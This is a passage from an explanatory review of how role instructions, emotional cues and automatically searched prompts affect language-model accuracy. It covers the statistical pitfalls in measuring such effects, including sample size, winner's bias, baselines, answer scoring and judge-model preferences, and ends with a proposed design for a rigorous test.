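An early prompt search found a phrase that looks like an emotional cue. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed language models earlier instructions with their scores and had them propose new short instructions for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The table gives the test accuracy of PaLM 2-L, a Google model from that year, when its answer began with each phrase.

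| Phrase | Origin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.0% |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure..." | An earlier search, on an OpenAI model | 58.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | Written by people | 71.8% |
| "Break this down." | The 2023 search | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | The 2023 search | 80.2% |

The famous phrase about a deep breath solved only four more of the 1,319 problems than the unemotional "Break this down." Both tell the model to work in steps, which probably accounts for nearly all of the gain. Search results can also transfer poorly between models. The phrase in the second row beat "Let's think step by step" by 43.0% to 40.7% on the OpenAI model but lost to it by 13 points on PaLM 2-L.

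These searches changed only the instructions. In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared searches over instructions with searches over examples and found that choosing examples mattered more. Even random search, which tries sets of examples and keeps the best, beat the leading methods for optimising instructions, although it used a plain, untuned instruction. Combining the two kinds of search worked best. An instruction search also produces correct answers when it scores prompts, and reusing these as examples consistently improved the results with almost no extra computation.

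Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, which introduced a search program called MIPRO. Good examples usually contributed most, but instructions mattered more when a task had conditional rules that a few examples couldn't convey. This makes sense because one sentence can state a rule such as "refund the customer unless the item was on sale" without separate examples for each case.

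Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) then found that optimised instructions alone could do better than instructions combined with examples. Their program, GEPA, has a language model read records of its own attempts, including its reasoning and feedback on what went wrong, and write a better instruction. GEPA keeps several prompts that do well on different questions, so it can retain a prompt with a useful idea even if that prompt's average score is lower. With GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO that searches over both instructions and examples, by over 10%. GEPA's prompts were up to nine times shorter because they had no examples.

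This doesn't quite reverse the 2024 result, because GEPA learns from written explanations of its errors while MIPROv2 learns mainly from scores, so the better feedback may matter more than the absence of examples. The models were also newer and better at following long instructions, and some of the tasks needed several steps, where one full example takes up a lot of the prompt.

GEPA's instructions look quite different from the phrases people add by hand. For a task that requires two searches to answer a question, the starting prompt was one line naming the inputs and the output. The final prompt, which had no role or emotional phrase, explained that the first search had already used the original question and that the second should look for what the first had missed.

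Other searches do propose roles and emotional cues. When MIPROv2 asks a language model for new instructions, it can add a hint to include a relevant persona or describe a high-stakes situation. If a prompt with a persona wins, the persona didn't necessarily help, because MIPROv2 scores whole prompts and a useless sentence can survive when the rest of the prompt is good. Removing the persona and scoring the prompt again on the held-out questions would show whether it helped.

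## Why studies reach different results

Careful studies of the same prompt phrase can disagree. Most role instructions and emotional cues change accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and many studies are too small to detect a difference of that size. Larger studies can still disagree because they score answers differently or use different baselines.

### Sample size

A benchmark is a sample of the questions people could ask, so every accuracy has a margin of error. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin is about

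$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model gets 10 of 20 questions right, the 95% margin of error on its score is 1.96 × √(0.25/20), or about 22 points either way, so its accuracy on similar questions could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. For a score of 90% on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, the margin is about 1.6 points. EmotionPrompt used 100 questions for most of its tasks, which gives a margin of up to 10 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

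A paired comparison is more precise. Take the earlier example, in which an added phrase fixes 40 of 1,000 answers and breaks 30. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, gives a common version of McNemar's test:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01} - n_{10}| - 1)^2}{n_{01} + n_{10}}$$

Here $n_{01}$ is the number of answers the phrase fixes and $n_{10}$ the number it breaks. The result is (10 − 1)²/70, or about 1.16, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A phrase with no effect would produce a value of 1.16 or more about 28% of the time. With 70 changed answers, the phrase would have to fix at least 44 and break no more than 26 to reach significance, a gain of 1.8 points.

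Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of questions that a paired test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of δ:

$$N^* = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

$\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the per-question score differences between the two prompts, which is roughly the share of questions that only one prompt gets right. If that share is 7% and the true gain is one percentage point, the test needs about 5,500 questions. A study that gave each prompt its own set of questions would need about 30,500 per prompt. Kotawala compared pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that testing both on the same questions typically cut the required number by a factor of 2.15. Using the same questions helps more when comparing prompts, because one model with two prompts gives the same answer far more often than two different models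 do.

Few studies of prompts use 5,500 questions. If a phrase adds one point and flips 7% of answers, 95% of studies with 1,000 questions will report something between a loss of 0.6 points and a gain of 2.6. One team could therefore honestly report that the phrase has no effect, and another that it adds two points.

Even large benchmarks can be too small to distinguish models with similar scores. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were too small to detect reliably with that many questions. The number rose to six after correcting for the tendency of questions from the same subject to favour the same model.

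### Picking winners

Zheng and colleagues tested 162 personas on 2,410 questions. If no persona had a real effect, but each changed whether 10% of the answers (241) were correct, with gains and losses equally likely, the net change for one persona would have a standard deviation of √241, or about 15.5 answers. That is 0.64 percentage points. The best of 162 such results would usually be about 2.7 standard deviations above zero, so the best persona would look about 1.7 points better than no persona by luck.

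*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) includes a general formula for this. On average, the measured gain of the best of *K* candidates exceeds its true gain by

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, $\kappa_K$ is how many standard deviations the best of *K* usually lies above the average, and $h^2$ is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. For the 162 personas, $h^2$ is 0, σ is 0.64 and $\kappa_K$ is 2.7. If real differences accounted for half of the same variance, the winner would look too good by about 0.9 points.

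Chance can also make a phrase look better than it is if researchers publish only the tests in which it seems to help. For example, if a phrase lowers scores by one point and a test's random error is typically also one point, the phrase will seem to help in about one test in six. In those tests, it will appear to raise scores by half a point on average.

As in automatic prompt search, the remedy for the winner's bias is to measure the winner on held-out questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) used this approach to study leaderboards, splitting each benchmark's tasks at random 200 times. It also showed that this bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so choosing on half of a benchmark makes the bias about 1.4 times as large. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a company that privately tried 20 versions of a model and published only the best one gained about 50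 points on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes.

Choosing the best persona separately for every question raises the score even more, and it has to. Let $Y_{i,p}$ be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly with persona *p* and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{p} Y_{i,p} \;\geq\; \max_{p}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_{i,p}$$

On the left, a question counts as correct if any persona gets it right, so adding a persona can never lower the score. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right, and each persona fixes a random sixth of the wrong answers while breaking the same number of right ones. Each persona alone would still score 70%. But with ten personas, only 16% of the questions the model first got wrong would be wrong under all of them, and the score would rise to 95%. Real personas tend to change the answers to the same uncertain questions,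 so the actual rise would be smaller.

In a similar test using paraphrases, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that accuracy rose by about 30 points in some cases when a question counted as correct if any wording worked. They see this as evidence that models contain more knowledge than their answers reliably show. That is plausible for their open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but much less so for multiple-choice tests, where a model guessing among four options would have a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries.

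A fair test of choosing a persona or emotion for each question must make the choice before anyone knows whether the answer is right. EmotionRL met this condition, and so did Zheng and colleagues' automatic methods.

### Percentages and baselines

A model whose accuracy rises from 85% to 90% has gained five percentage points, improved by 6% in relative terms and made a third fewer errors. All three figures correctly describe the same result. EmotionPrompt's 115% was a relative improvement.

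The choice of baseline can turn a null result into a large effect. On the strictest of the three standards that Meincke and colleagues used, GPT-4o scored 7.1 points lower with "Please answer the following question" than with the standard prompt, which included a formatting sentence. It scored one point higher with the polite prompt than with a prompt that had no formatting sentence, and that difference was not significant. The polite prompt probably lacked the formatting sentence too, so politeness most likely did not cause the seven-point loss. The standard prompt also described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so even the baseline contained a mild role instruction.

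Some comparisons are unequal in other ways. In their review of 21 papers, Luz de Araujo and colleagues criticise one that used a stronger model to process the answers written with personas. Any gain could then come from the stronger model rather than the personas.

Most studies of roles and emotional cues also lack a control for prompt length like Ovcharov's random text.

### Reading the answers

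A scoring program can create a difference that isn't in the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks with 12 differently worded prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. That was with scoring by the probabilities of the answer options. When a judge model read the replies and compared them with the correct answer, Gemma scored about 90% with every template, and the standard deviation fell from 28 points to half a point. (The paper gives the judged scores a range of 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It was probably 1.7.)

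The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Judge models aren't always necessary, because on competition mathematics a program that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge.

Hua and colleagues conclude that models are much less sensitive to wording than researchers believed, and that the template hardly affects whether answers are correct. This is true of the averages but less so of single questions. They had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others.

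### Sensitivity to wording

Older studies found large differences between prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites one study with a gap of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning, and another in which the best prompt for the chat version of Llama 2 70B beat the worst by 45 points. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that rigid scoring may account for some of these gaps.

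Faghih and colleagues measured how sensitive 13 models, from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-4.1, were to the wording of factual and mathematics questions. They had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase the questions, and two automatic checks rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. Accuracy usually changed by no more than about five points, but many individual answers changed. Qwen3-4B solved 90.8% of the GSM8K problems with the original wording and 90.7% by majority vote across the wordings. Yet the original wording and the majority vote gave different results on 5.7% of the problems, and 23% of the problems got more than one result across the wordings.

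Their headline figure, that paraphrasing changes the result on up to 23% of questions, is harder to interpret. On the factual benchmarks, they sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Qwen3-1.7B's results changed on 22% of the SimpleQA questions, but it got only 1.1% of the questions right, so most of those changes must have been between giving a wrong answer and giving none.

On GSM8K, the average paraphrase also scored lower than the original question for every model, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Zhao and colleagues saw similar losses when they rewrote GSM8K problems to sound emotional. Some of the drop for paraphrases may come from bad ones, since human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of those they checked asked the same thing as the original. One faulty paraphrase in a set would lower the average but rarely change the majority, and the majority scores were much closer to the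 original.

Rewording a prompt can change results by a few points, which is as much as most reported effects of roles and emotional cues, so Luz de Araujo and Roth's comparison of personas with paraphrases was useful. Larger models and models with reasoning turned on were more consistent, but their results still varied.

### Judge models

Judge models tend to favour longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judge models compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although the summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When the team held every summary to 10% of its article's length, that figure fell to 57%.

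Judges differ in how much they prefer longer or formatted answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In other pairs, both answers had the same content, but one was plain text and the other used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge would call both kinds of pair a tie. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other.

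| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude chose shorter answers slightly more often, but the margin was six pairs, so it may be noise. The preference for markdown is much stronger, and the two people who judged 30 of the pairs hardly shared it. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time on the same pairs.

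If a role makes answers longer and adds bullet points, a Gemini judge may therefore rate them as better when GPT-4o would not. Soumik didn't test Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge that Xiao and colleagues used, and its preferences may differ from those of the larger Claude model.

Judges can be biased toward longer answers, but people also often want detail. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), GPT-4 compared its own answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Its answers won 16% of the time when the prompt asked for concise answers and 66% when it asked for detailed ones. Human raters gave similar results, 11% and 62%. When the reference answers were of similar length, GPT-4's answers won 28% and 55% of its comparisons, so length accounted for almost half of the gap. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) instead corrects for length statistically, which raised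 the correlation between its ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

The order in which judges see two summaries can also affect the result. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and made the judges pick a winner. Depending on the judge and the layout, 24% to 53% of the verdicts changed with the order, usually in favour of whichever summary was next to the article. Soumik found almost no effect of order, probably because his judges could declare a tie. In Zarei and colleagues' study, allowing ties and having the judge consider each criterion first cut the disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, which supports this explanation.

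When a study uses a language model to judge outputs, the judge's instructions are also a prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), verdicts agreed poorly across several rewordings of the same instructions. Human annotators rated the rewordings 76 out of 100 for equivalence, so small differences in meaning may explain some of the disagreement.

### Ceilings, old models and mixed averages

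A benchmark that is too easy can hide a useful effect. If a phrase removed a tenth of a model's errors, it would raise accuracy from 50% to 55% on a hard test but only from 95% to 95.5% on GSM8K, a gain of about seven correct answers. Zhao and colleagues' GSM8K test of emotional cues had this problem, although it could still have shown a drop in accuracy.

Old results may also be impossible to check. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 papers they reviewed tested only OpenAI models, often described just as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-3.5". OpenAI has released several versions under each name, and nobody can rerun an experiment on a version it has withdrawn. When newer models give a different result, as in the second version of Zheng and colleagues' paper, the effect may have disappeared or the original finding may have been wrong.

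Finally, an average depends on the mix of questions. Xiao and colleagues found a small gain on advice (0.027) and a larger loss on explanations (0.116). Because 75% of their questions asked for advice, these average out to a loss of about 0.009, which looks like no effect. With 85% advice questions, the average would have been a gain of 0.006, and with 50%, a loss of 0.045. Three studies with the same model, roles and judge could therefore correctly report a gain, a loss and no effect if their mixes of questions differed.

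### A test that could settle a claim

Suppose someone claims that "You are an expert in biology" makes a particular model at least two points more accurate on biology exam questions. Before testing this, researchers should write down the exact model version, the scoring rule and the two-point threshold. A trial with a few hundred questions would show how often the role changes an answer. If it changes 7% of answers, detecting a two-point gain would take about 1,400 questions by Kotawala's formula.

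The researchers should give the model each question by itself, with each of five wordings of the role, and with each of five neutral sentences of about the same length. The neutral sentences show whether any added text has the same effect, and the different wordings keep the result from depending on one lucky phrase. With three runs of each version, the test takes 46,200 calls to the model, which is affordable for short answers. The researchers should not tell the model to reply with only a letter unless people will use it that way.

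Researchers should use the same program to extract answers from the replies to every version of a prompt, and report how many replies it couldn't parse for each version. They should also check a random sample by hand without knowing which prompt produced which reply.

For each question, let $d_i$ be the share of correct answers with the role minus the share with the neutral sentences. The average gain and its 95% interval are

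$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. Averaging over runs and wordings first means that *n* is still 1,400, because asking the same question again doesn't add a new question. If *s* is 0.25, the margin is 1.3 points. An average gain of 0.4 points would then have an interval from −0.9 to 1.7, which rules out the claimed two points. An average gain of 1.0 would have an interval from −0.3 to 2.3 and settle nothing, so the test would need more questions. A lack of significance alone doesn't show that a role is useless. Joshi and colleagues could treat praise and threats as equivalent because their whole interval lay within half a point of zero.

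The researchers should repeat the calculation with the plain question in place of the neutral sentences, since that is the choice a user faces. Making two comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, and the Holm procedure, which *LLMAdBench* also uses, corrects for this. The smaller of the two *p*-values must be below 0.025 to count as significant. If it is, the other counts as significant if it is below 0.05. If the researchers also want to recommend the best of the five wordings, they should choose it on half of the questions and report its accuracy on the other half.

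To test a claim about tone or clarity, researchers should use the same prompts but score the answers differently. People should rate at least a sample of the answers, and a judge model should see each pair in both orders and be allowed to call a tie. The researchers should also report answer length and the results for each kind of question. If they publish the prompts, questions and raw replies, others can repeat the test when the company replaces the model.
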